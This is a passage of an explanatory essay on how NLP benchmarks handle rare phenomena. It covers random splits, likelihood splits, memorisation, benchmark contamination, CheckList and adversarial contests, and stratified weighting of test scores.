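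Gorman and Bedrick conclude that the Stanford tagger's advantage over LAPOS isn't a real improvement. The OntoNotes result supports this well. The random-split result supports it less, because the Stanford tagger still scored at least as high as LAPOS on 18 of the 20 splits, and the researchers used a strict significance threshold to account for running 20 tests.

Gorman and Bedrick recommend comparing systems on many random splits, and Szymański and Gorman (2020) developed a statistical method for doing so across several datasets. This reduces the influence of any one test set, but frequent cases still appear in both the training and test data of every random split. Scores in the tagging experiment were slightly higher on the random splits than on the standard one, which Gorman and Bedrick attribute to sentences from the same document appearing in both training and test data.

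*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared random splits with new text from similar sources, such as tweets from a later day. It also tested two deliberately hard splits. One put the longest sentences in the test set, and the other made the test items as different as possible from the training items. The scores below are the share of a simple baseline's errors that a system eliminated, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the baseline.

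| Task | Random split | Longest sentences | Most dissimilar items | New text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Noticing that two words have been swapped | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Telling which word a sentence contains | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
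| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits overestimated performance on new text in all six tasks, and in a seventh that involved rating translations. Harder splits often did too. Scores were better on the longest sentences than on new text in five of the seven tasks, and better on the items least similar to the training data in four. The choice of test also changed which version of the part-of-speech tagger ranked higher. Removing its final layer lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952, but raised its score on new text from 0.927 to 0.930.

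Søgaard and colleagues describe the new text as the least that users would expect a system to handle, but some of it differs from the training text in more than date. The new text for labelling parts of speech came from Xinhua, the Chinese news agency, instead of the Wall Street Journal, and they accept that different annotators could explain the lower score there. The experiment is good evidence that random splits overestimate accuracy on the next batch of text, though it can't separate the effect of near-copies in the training data from that of a new source or a later date.

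### Testing on the unlikely items

Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, keep the source, date and annotators the same and change only which items go where. Their method uses the language model GPT-2 to decide which items are rare:

1. Divide the dataset at random into three parts. For each part, train GPT-2 further on the other two, so that it never scores an item it has learned from.
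2. Give each item x the score s(x) = log p(x), its log-probability under GPT-2. If an item has two sentences, use the probability of the second given the first.
3. Put the lowest-scoring items, up to a chosen share of the dataset, in the evaluation set and the rest in the training set.
4. Divide the evaluation set at random into a development set, for choosing settings, and a test set.

Long sentences have low probabilities simply because they contain more words, so in a second version Godbole and Jia grouped items by length and took the least likely from each group. They applied both versions to Spider (translating questions into database commands), SNLI (the sentence pairs described earlier), and BoolQ (yes/no questions about passages).

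| | Random split | Unlikely items | Unlikely items, length controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base on Spider | 78.6 | 66.0 | 71.3 |
| RoBERTa-large on SNLI | 90.5 | 82.4 | 79.2 |
| People on SNLI | 88.7 | 83.6 | 84.4 |
| ELECTRA-large on BoolQ | 85.5 | 82.6 | 82.1 |

Unlikely items may be harder for reasons other than rarity, such as length. T5-base lost 12.6 points on Spider, and controlling for length removed 5.3 of them. On SNLI, however, controlling for length made the test harder.

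Typing errors and wrong labels are another possible cause, because a misspelled sentence is unlikely too. Godbole and Jia found several misspellings among RoBERTa-large's mistakes on SNLI, including "There is a crown outdoors" where the writer meant "crowd". Only a small fraction of the mistakes came from wrong or ambiguous labels. Other examples required knowledge of unusual things, such as crowdsurfing or the toy Lincoln Logs.

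The human scores, which come from the tenth or so of SNLI that five people had labelled, give a rough upper limit on the effect of bad items. People lost 5.1 points on the unlikely items and RoBERTa-large lost 8.1, so flawed or confusing items could account for more than half of the model's drop. With length controlled, people lost 4.3 points and the model lost 11.3, which is much better evidence that the model had trouble with rare sentences.

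Harder tasks explain only a little of the drop in score on Spider. In another version of the split that used GPT-2 without further training, T5-base scored 64.8 on the development set, compared with 80.6 for a random split. Unlikely questions tend to need more complicated database commands, so Godbole and Jia reweighted the random-split results to match the new mix of difficulty and got 77.2. The mix therefore explains 3.4 points of the 15.8-point drop, and T5-base did worse on the unlikely questions at every level of difficulty.

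Godbole and Jia also reversed the split, training on unlikely items and testing on likely ones. ELECTRA-large scored 96.7 on SNLI, higher than its 91.0 on a random split, so a mismatch between training and test data evidently isn't enough to lower a score. But this result would also occur if likely sentences were easier in general. A better experiment would test on the same unlikely items twice, once with similar items in the training data and once without.

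### When memorising is the best strategy

So far, memorising looks like a cheap substitute for generalising. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that when data has a long tail, a system may have to memorise single examples to get close to the best possible accuracy. He defines memorising by its effect. Roughly, a learning method memorises the label y of an example x to the degree that

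P(answers y on x, trained with the example) − P(answers y on x, trained without it)

is large. A high value means that nothing else in the training data would have taught the system the answer.

The endings of French nouns give some clues to their gender, but a learner who has met a noun once must often either remember its gender or guess. Suppose that every word in the imaginary language has one of two genders, with no clues to which. After a million training tokens, about 3.6% of the tokens in a new text belong to types that occurred exactly once in training. A learner that remembers single occurrences gets all of those tokens right, while one that ignores them as too little evidence gets half right and so scores 1.8 points lower overall.

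The learner can't memorise only the useful examples among those it sees once, because it has no way to recognise them. A word seen once may turn up again soon or never, and its label may be wrong. The survey *SoK* (2023) describes mislabelled training items as statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare groups. If too many labels are wrong, memorising all the examples seen once can do more harm than good.

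Evidence for the theory in real language is still limited. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was, by its own account, the first to test the theory on NLP tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites supporting experiments on images and language but says it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to typical datasets.

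If the theory is right, memorising and generalising aren't opposites. A learner that remembers a noun's gender from one sentence and uses it correctly in another has done both. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a system can also handle new combinations of rare things it has memorised. A correct answer that depended on one training example can therefore still show generalisation, if the test item was different enough from that example. BART's memorised answers to repeated questions hardly helped it with anything else, whereas knowing a noun's gender helps with other sentences that contain the noun.

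### Common and rare tasks on the web

A language model trained on much of the web has seen nearly every ordinary word and construction, so far fewer test items will be completely new to it. But some things are still much more common on the web than others. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether these differences affect models' performance on tasks where frequency shouldn't matter.

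One task was decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". The procedure is the same for all 25 possible shifts, but three are much more common on the web. A shift of 1 is the obvious textbook example, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people in online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on the three common shifts and under 3% on each of the other 22.

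A test made from ciphers found on the web would consist mostly of the three common shifts, so GPT-4 would appear fairly good at shift ciphers. If every shift were weighted equally, its average score would be about 11% at most.

Other pairs of tasks gave similar results:

| Common task | GPT-4 | Rare task | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of some words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
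| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

In a large sample of web text, "alphabetical order" was about 150 times as common as "reverse alphabetical order", while the phrases for ascending and descending numerical order were about equally common. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), so reversing the order is evidently not hard in itself.

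GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was. When it decoded messages with a shift of 13, it got 51% right if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% if it was a string of jumbled words. Its errors were often fluent. With a shift of 12, for instance, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

McCoy and colleagues used plain instructions. They note that asking a model to work step by step can raise accuracy substantially, and they don't claim that language models can't do the rare tasks. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. The model joined the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and the second letters with 99.9%, and it did about equally well on the common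 and rare versions of all the original task pairs.

The difference returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview was much better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also wrote far more reasoning when joining the second letters of words than the first letters, although its accuracy was nearly the same. A benchmark that records only right and wrong answers would miss that difference until the tasks were hard enough to cause errors.

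Both models are old, and a current model that can run code could decode any shift with a few lines of Python, so the accuracies are weak evidence about what models can do now. The comparison between shifts of 2 and 3 still clearly shows how success on common cases can look like having learned a general procedure.

### Tracing test items to their sources

Lewis and colleagues could compare each test question with about 79,000 training questions. The training text of a large language model is too large for anyone to read, and most developers don't publish it. Web-scale training therefore exposes a model to more material but makes it hard to know what that material included. Researchers call the presence of test items in training data *contamination*.

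One approach is to search the web text from which developers typically draw. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built an index of 46 terabytes of such text and looked for items from 24 benchmarks. They took every stretch of 50 characters that begins at a word in an item, and calculated

η = stretches that occur in the web text / all stretches in the item

An item counted as "suspicious" if η was at least 20% and as "dirty" if it was at least 80%. Twelve of the benchmarks had more than trivial contamination, with SQuAD reaching 40%. But for reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage and not the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so copies on the web are to be expected, and a model that has read a passage hasn't necessarily seen the questions about it. Matches for benchmarks without passages are more worrying, because most of the matching questions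 appeared with the right answer.

Finding out what a particular model learned from requires its actual training data, because a web search can't show this. The developers of the OLMo models publish that data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an OLMo model's answer and the model's entire training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens.

Exact matching misses test items whose content appears in the training data in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for these *semantic duplicates* in Olmo 3's training data, searching 1% of the general text and all the data from the later stages of training. A program picked out the passages closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged whether learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other.

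Researchers found semantic duplicates in the training data for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained another function that does this. The filters that developers have described for removing test items caught very few of the duplicates. For Codeforces, the best filter removed 6.5% of them, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, all the filters together removed 0.6%.

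To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose as much on the items that had not been rewritten as on those that had. It did not rise on a related test of detective stories. The researchers use the term *shallow generalisation* for a model getting better at a benchmark's other items without getting better at similar tasks. If they are right, removing items that have duplicates in the training data, as Lewis and colleagues did, won't fully correct the score.

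The flat result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective stories, barely above the 24% expected from guessing. A test this hard for the model may not show a real improvement. Results also varied by benchmark. Rewritten MBPP exercises raised accuracy on a separate programming test from 55% to 67%, so that gain extended beyond MBPP. Rewritten logic puzzles hardly helped, and one version lowered the score.

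Those experiments used far more duplicates than ordinary training data contains. In a more realistic experiment, the researchers mixed 500 rewritten MuSR items, four for each of 125 test items, into 10,000 training examples. Accuracy on the other 125 test items was 10 to 11 points higher than after training without duplicates, in all three models. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the version trained without duplicates got worse during training.

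The rate of four per 10,000 for each item was estimated from MBPP and may be too high for this purpose. MBPP has about 420 items in these experiments, so at that rate 17% of all training examples would duplicate one of them, unless many examples match several items. Such overlap is plausible for short Python exercises, which resemble one another. In the MuSR experiment, however, the researchers wrote each duplicate to match a single item, so 5% of the training data duplicated items from one small benchmark.

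Spiesberger and colleagues also consider a more basic objection. Developers may simply aim to include every common task in the training data, and users whose tasks are covered have little reason to care how far a model generalises beyond them. This defence of the models is reasonable, and it is strongest for common tasks. Easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a duplicate than harder ones, and MBPP consists of exercises that programmers have written out many times. An unusual problem is less likely to be in the training data, and a high score on duplicated exercises is poor evidence that the model will solve it.

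## How can a benchmark measure rare phenomena fairly?

A random sample needs about 48,000 items to usefully measure a phenomenon found in 0.2% of inputs, so researchers who study such phenomena usually collect examples on purpose. Godbole and Jia used a language model to find unlikely sentences, whatever made them unlikely. Other researchers target particular phenomena by writing examples, holding contests to break systems, drawing on databases of obscure events, or searching large corpora. These methods are good at revealing failures, but they make it harder to tell how often users would encounter those failures.

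### Testing one ability at a time

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed a method from software engineering and called it CheckList. Testers fill in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple examples with known answers, such as "The food is not poor" for a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative.
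- An *invariance test* makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one city with another, and checks that the answer stays the same.
- A *directional test* makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make the program rate it as more positive.

Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test sentiment programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained on film reviews. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the three commercial programs failed at least 90% of the time, BERT 85% and RoBERTa 7%. Yet on ordinary review sentences containing a negation, BERT was right 91.5% of the time and RoBERTa 93.9%. Although 18% of the review sentences contain a negation, presumably few are of the kind that BERT gets wrong, or the sentences contain other clues to the answer.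 CheckList revealed a failure that the standard test had hidden, but it can't measure how often users would encounter it.

Large numbers of examples can also give false confidence. CheckList's templates turn one idea into hundreds of sentences by varying the words. In a study where 18 people spent two hours testing a model, those with templates averaged 198 examples per test, compared with 7 for those without any help. But 198 sentences from one template all use the same construction, so a narrow confidence interval around their failure rate applies only to that template, not to negation in general.

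Participants with templates found an average of 6.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing, compared with 2.2 for the unaided group. A third group, which had only the list of abilities, found 5.5, so most of the benefit apparently came from knowing what to look for. Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing it, and Ribeiro and colleagues point out that passing their fairness tests shows only that a model isn't bad enough to fail something simple.

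*CURRICULUM* (Chen and Gao, 2022) collects 36 datasets, each for one phenomenon, ranging from negation to puns and deductive reasoning. Chen and Gao converted them all to the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then gave a version of RoBERTa extra training on 10 to 1,000 examples per label, a method called *inoculation*. If this training fixes a failure, the original training data probably lacked the phenomenon; otherwise, the model has a more serious weakness. RoBERTa reached high accuracy on about 64% of the phenomena and failed to improve much on 25%.

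A model can also improve by learning a shortcut. To check for this, Chen and Gao trained another model on only the second sentence of each pair, which shouldn't be enough to find the answer. It scored well on a third of the datasets anyway, so a high score on those is weak evidence that a model has learned the phenomenon.

Chen and Gao also split each dataset into simple and hard items, trained RoBERTa on one part and tested it on the other. It generalised across the split on 22.2% of the phenomena and failed on 58.3%. The split may have caused some of these failures. Items counted as hard if a trained model gave their answers a low probability, so the hard part could consist largely of exceptions to some shortcut. On relational knowledge, RoBERTa scored 98% when it trained and tested on hard items, compared with 83% for simple ones, so the hard items weren't hard to learn. It scored 38%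 when it trained on simple items and tested on hard ones, which would be expected if a shortcut that worked on the simple items gave wrong answers on the hard ones.

### Inviting people to break systems

Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, describe a contest called Build It Break It. They argue that standard learning, like standard testing, encourages systems to ignore rare phenomena. Training usually weights every error equally, so ignoring a sufficiently rare phenomenon adds almost nothing to a system's total training error.

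In the first phase of the contest, "builders" made systems that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. "Breakers" then looked at the systems' answers on sample data and made minimal pairs by slightly changing real review sentences. Finally, the builders ran their systems on the pairs. A pair "broke" a system if the system got exactly one of the two sentences right. For example, a breaker might change "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", hoping the system would treat "mad" as a negative word.

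Each breaker team j received the score

score(j) = (1/N) Σ acc_i × (share of j's pairs that broke system i)

where N is the number of systems and acc_i is the accuracy of system i on ordinary data. Breaking a good system therefore earned more than breaking a poor one. Teams from Utrecht and Ohio State, which made varied changes to wording, grammar and meaning, scored 31.2 and 28.7. Two teams that generated sentences with programs scored 19.3 and 7.5.

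Between 24% and 29% of the pairs broke each of the six systems, whose average F1 scores ranged from 0.457 to 0.528. A deliberately simple system that used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words had the highest F1, and one that combined words according to the sentence's grammatical structure had the lowest.

The share of broken pairs is a poor measure of a system's quality, because a pair counts as broken only if the system gets exactly one of its two sentences right. If a system gets each sentence right with probability p, independently, the expected share of broken pairs is 2p(1 − p). This is 18% for a system with 90% accuracy and also for one with 10%. Ettinger and colleagues reported F1 as well as the share of broken pairs.

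Minimal pairs are more useful for finding the cause of a failure. One breaker took a review that called a film "a little too willing" to indulge itself and changed the phrase to "just willing enough". All six systems got the original right and the new version wrong. But the new version still called the film "bizarre (and sometimes repulsive)", so some readers would disagree with the breaker's positive label. Ettinger and colleagues found several labels questionable and recommend that outsiders check the labels in future contests.

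### Starting from obscure events

Ilievski, Postma and Vossen found that datasets for word meanings and names strongly favour popular ones. Postma, Ilievski and Vossen responded with *SemEval-2018 Task 5* (2018), a test built mostly from records of gun violence in the United States. Each record gave the date, place and people involved, with links to news reports. A typical question asked how many killing incidents happened in Columbus, Mississippi, in 2016. A system had to exclude killings there in 2017 and shootings in Columbus, Georgia, and recognise when two articles described the same incident.

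The researchers connect their design requirements with *Moving away from semantic overfitting in disambiguation datasets* (Postma, Ilievski and colleagues, 2016). The data had to include many incidents of each kind, several articles about the same incident, events with little media coverage, and incidents that were easy to confuse with one another. A program generated hundreds of thousands of possible questions, and the researchers kept those with many correct incidents and many similar but incorrect ones. They added reports of fires and business news, so that "fire" could refer to a gun, a building or an employee.

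The best system counted incidents correctly for 26% of the questions and people for 30%. A simple word-matching program got 18% of the incident questions right. The system that was best at finding the relevant articles got only 17% right, so finding the right articles evidently wasn't enough to count the incidents in them.

These scores don't show how much of the difficulty came from rarity, because there was no matching set of questions about famous events. Counting incidents across several articles might be hard even when the people involved are well known. *TailNLG*, the 2026 test of little-known names by Draetta and colleagues, also picks its subjects from a database but includes well-known ones for comparison, so it could show that the effect of rarity was small.

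Some categories in the 2018 task were also tiny. Only four of the incident questions were about people losing their jobs. The word-matching program got two right (95% confidence interval 7% to 93%) and the overall winner got none (0% to 60%), so these questions give almost no evidence about which was better.

### Searching a corpus with a language model

A database can supply obscure people and events, but rarely a list of sentences with an unusual construction. Weissweiler, Köksal and Schütze (2024), in *Hybrid Human-LLM Corpus Construction and LLM Evaluation for Rare Linguistic Phenomena*, looked for sentences like "She sneezed the foam off her cappuccino". The verb "sneeze" doesn't normally mean moving something, so the idea of motion comes from the construction. Grammar alone isn't enough to find such sentences, because "I would take that into account" has the same structure and nothing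 in it moves. The search had three steps:

1. A parser went through comments from the website Reddit and kept sentences with the right grammatical structure.
2. GPT-3.5 read 20,408 of these sentences and flagged 1,303 as likely examples.
3. The researchers read the flagged sentences and confirmed 632.

This gave them 765 sentences, including 133 examples they had already found. They estimated that finding the same number of examples by reading sentences without GPT-3.5's help would have taken about three times as much human work, even assuming the high rate of examples in their development data.

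As a phenomenon gets rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged sentences. On the development data, 84% of the sentences that GPT-3.5 flagged were real examples, but in the final search only 49% were. Rarity can explain the whole difference. In the development data, 26% of the sentences were real examples, and GPT-3.5 found half of them and wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the other sentences. If it also found half of the real examples in the final search, then real examples made up about 6% of the sentences there, and it wrongly flagged 3.5% of the rest, about the same rate as before. With the same error rates and a phenomenon found in 0.2% of sentences, someone would have to check about 36 flagged sentences to find one real example, which is still far fewer than the 500 they would have to read without GPT-3.5.

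The half of the real examples that GPT-3.5 missed is a more serious problem. Weissweiler and colleagues chose their prompt partly by its cost per confirmed example, which doesn't account for the examples a prompt misses. A GPT-4 prompt found 82% of the real examples but cost about 12 times as much to run. If the sentences GPT-3.5 missed are also harder for other models, the resulting test is too easy.

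To test whether models understood the construction, the researchers asked whether the object was moving, then replaced the verb with "throw" and asked again. A model passed an item if it answered yes both times. The best model, a version of Mixtral, passed 70% of the items, and GPT-4 passed 57%. The researchers conclude that all the models struggle with the construction, but most of GPT-4's failures don't support this. On 32% of the items, GPT-4 didn't answer yes even with "throw", so it had trouble with the question itself. It answered no to the original and yes to "throw" on only 11%. When it was right about "throw", it was also right about the original 84% of the time.

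Researchers have since combined real sentences with written tests. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), Scivetti and colleagues took sentences from a corpus of about 500 hand-collected examples and used templates to write statements about them. Because templates could give away the answer, the team also tested models on freely written statements. Models did better on those, so the templates don't seem to have made the test easier. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) uses a language model to label examples of a construction with "consider", and notes that earlier automatic methods usually worked for only one language and one phenomenon. Better annotation tools should make it much cheaper to collect examples of many constructions.

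### What population does the score represent?

In all these tests, the researchers' choices determine how common each phenomenon is, and this can decide which system scores higher. Suppose that system A gets 95% of head items and 60% of tail items right, while system B gets 93% and 80%. A has the higher average if tail items make up less than about 9% of the test, and B does if they make up more. Unless the mix matches some real use, neither average is the accuracy any user would get.

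Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object mainly to adversarial filtering, which keeps only the items that an existing model gets wrong. They argue that this guarantees low scores for current models without measuring the abilities people care about. Filtering can remove every example of a phenomenon that the existing model handles well, so a new model could fail on that phenomenon without losing any points.

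Adversarial filtering also rewards models for being different from the model used to filter. If two models each get 90% of items right and never make the same mistake, the first will score 0% and the second 100% on a test made of the first model's mistakes. Bowman and Dahl add that an unreasonable test could be built for any imperfect model by using only the items it gets wrong.

They are also wary of tests that experts write from scratch. These tests are useful for diagnosing particular failures, but experts tend to write about phenomena they already study, so a broad benchmark built this way could set the wrong priorities.

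Bowman and Dahl want test sets to include the full range of words and constructions found in the relevant kind of text, and they complain that crowdsourced datasets contain too many easy, repetitive cases. They also see problems with natural data, since people only ask a product questions they think it can answer. One approach they find promising is to start with a good crowdsourced dataset and have experts fill the gaps, citing Build It Break It as an example.

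The easiest approach is to report a separate score for each phenomenon instead of an average. If a system fails on most sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", that is worth knowing whatever else is in the test. Ribeiro and colleagues intend CheckList to complement ordinary benchmarks, so its failure rates don't need to be combined into an overall score. But a developer can't tell from separate scores alone which failures to fix first.

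In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020), published before Bowman and Dahl's paper, Linzen makes a more ambitious argument, questioning whether an ordinary test set represents anything better. Crowdworkers often contradict a sentence by adding "not", so a system can score well on a random split by treating "not" as a sign of contradiction. This rule works only because of how people made the dataset. It would label "the man is awake" and "the man is not sleeping" a contradiction, although the first sentence implies the second.

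Linzen argues that systems should be judged by how people think the task ought to be done. People generalise in consistent ways to sentence structures that are rare or absent in the language they have encountered, and he wants systems to do the same. He proposes *normative evaluation*, in which experts write controlled examples that are hard to solve with shortcuts, and systems don't train on the benchmark. The examples describe correct behaviour and don't target any particular model, so they avoid rewarding models for making different mistakes.

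This is a strong reply to anyone who treats a random split as neutral. It is weaker against Bowman and Dahl, who also distrust many of those datasets and whose worry about experts' interests applies to normative tests too. The two papers also have different purposes. Linzen wants to know whether a system generalises as people do, which doesn't depend on how often each construction occurs, but a company that wants to know how many errors its customers will see needs those frequencies.

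### Collecting extra examples and weighting them

A benchmark can include many examples of a rare phenomenon and still give an overall score for real use. Its makers sample each phenomenon separately, then weight the accuracy on each by its share of the target population. Statisticians call this *stratified sampling*. The overall accuracy is again Σ t_k a_k, where t_k is the share of phenomenon k and a_k the accuracy on it. With n_k sampled items for each phenomenon, the standard error is

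SE = √(Σ t_k² a_k(1 − a_k)/n_k)

Suppose a test has 900 ordinary items and 100 items with a phenomenon found in 0.2% of inputs. A system is right on 88% of the ordinary items and 50% of the others. Averaging all 1,000 items gives 84.2%, which is too low because the rare phenomenon makes up 10% of the test. Weighting each group by its share of inputs gives 0.998 × 88% + 0.002 × 50% = 87.9%.

The standard error of the ordinary part is √(0.88 × 0.12/900), or 1.08 points. The rare part's standard error is 5 points, which falls to 0.01 when multiplied by its share. The overall standard error is therefore still 1.08 points, compared with 1.03 for 1,000 random items, but the testers now know the system's accuracy on the rare phenomenon to within about 10 points.

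The same method works for many phenomena at once. In the earlier example, the tail consisted of 100 phenomena that each made up 0.2% of use. A test with 100 items for each phenomenon and 1,000 for the head would have 11,000 items. It would measure accuracy on each phenomenon to within about 10 points, with an overall standard error of about 0.6 points. A random sample would need more than four times as many items to measure each phenomenon that precisely.

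Two papers use this approach for other purposes. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) shrinks a money-laundering detection test by keeping every illicit transaction and sampling the harmless ones, which get larger weights to make up for those left out. The share of illicit transactions that a model catches therefore has no sampling error. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups a model's answers by the model's reported confidence, has people check a random sample from each group, and weights the results by group size. The overall estimate is valid even if the confidence values are inaccurate, because they only determine how the answers are grouped.

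Weighting removes the arbitrary mix from the overall score, which resolves that part of the objection. It also makes experts' choice of phenomena matter less. If they choose badly, they waste effort on extra examples but don't bias the overall score, because the phenomena they overlooked still occur among the ordinary items at their natural frequency.

To measure a rare phenomenon fairly, a benchmark needs a random sample of the ways it occurs in real use. Examples from templates or from people trying to break a system aren't such a sample. BERT's failure rate ranged from 13% to 98% on CheckList's negation templates, but was only 8.5% on the natural sentences with a negation that were tested. Multiplying the template failure rates by the frequency of negation would therefore exaggerate the number of errors in real use.

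### What weighting costs

Weighting the score requires an estimate of each phenomenon's share of use. For a single rare phenomenon, a rough estimate is good enough. If the share in the example were 0.4% rather than 0.2%, the weighted score would fall by less than 0.1 points. Errors matter much more for the tail as a whole. If accuracy is 95% on the head and 60% on the tail, a tester who believes the tail makes up 10% of use when it really makes up 20% will overestimate overall accuracy by 3.5 points. An exam with no target population has no shares to estimate.

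Testers also need a way to find the phenomenon. A word is easy to search for, but finding a word sense or a construction like the one in the sneezing example requires a detector, which will make mistakes. The overall score can still be accurate despite these mistakes if testers group inputs by whether the detector flagged them, sample from both groups, and weight each group's score by the group's size. They can count each group exactly by running the detector on all the inputs.

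Using a detector to collect examples of a rare phenomenon can bias the measured accuracy on it. Suppose a detector finds half of the examples, and a system gets 80% of those right but only 40% of the ones the detector misses. The system's true accuracy on the phenomenon is 60%, but its measured accuracy will be 80%. To discover this, testers would have to look for missed examples among the unflagged inputs. If the phenomenon makes up 0.2% of inputs, they would find about one missed example per 1,000 unflagged inputs.

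Nobody can list every phenomenon, since vocabulary keeps growing and grammar keeps producing new combinations. Bowman and Dahl doubt that anyone will have a thorough enough list for most language tasks. Even a careful study may cover very little. Scivetti and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that their work on "let alone" concerns one construction in one language. An unlisted phenomenon still counts toward the weighted score but gets no separate result.

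### What to report

Readers can judge most of these problems for themselves if a benchmark's makers report how they built it. For the example above, the results might look like this:

| | Share of use | Test items | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | 99.8% | 900 | 88% | 86–90% |
| Rare phenomenon | 0.2% | 100 | 50% | 40–60% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 1,000 | 87.9% | 86–90% |

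Four kinds of information would go with such a table:

- **Source.** Where and when the makers got the items, what they filtered out, and who wrote or labelled them. If they used a model to find or select items, they should name it, because the choice can favour some systems over others.
- **Genres.** How many items and separate documents come from each genre, with a score for each.
- **Counts.** How many examples of each phenomenon the test contains, how the makers found them and how they estimated its share of use. Sentences from one template or document shouldn't count as independent examples.
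- **Intervals.** A confidence interval for each score, including the scores on phenomena with only a few examples.

Researchers may ignore these details even when they are published. Linzen notes that GLUE, a collection of English tests, reported separate scores for each task and included examples written by experts, but these received much less attention than its headline number. He suggests that reviewers insist on a full breakdown by phenomenon in every paper, and that alternative headline scores reward a large gain in one category even if small losses elsewhere cancel it out. Such scores would give developers a reason to work on rare phenomena.
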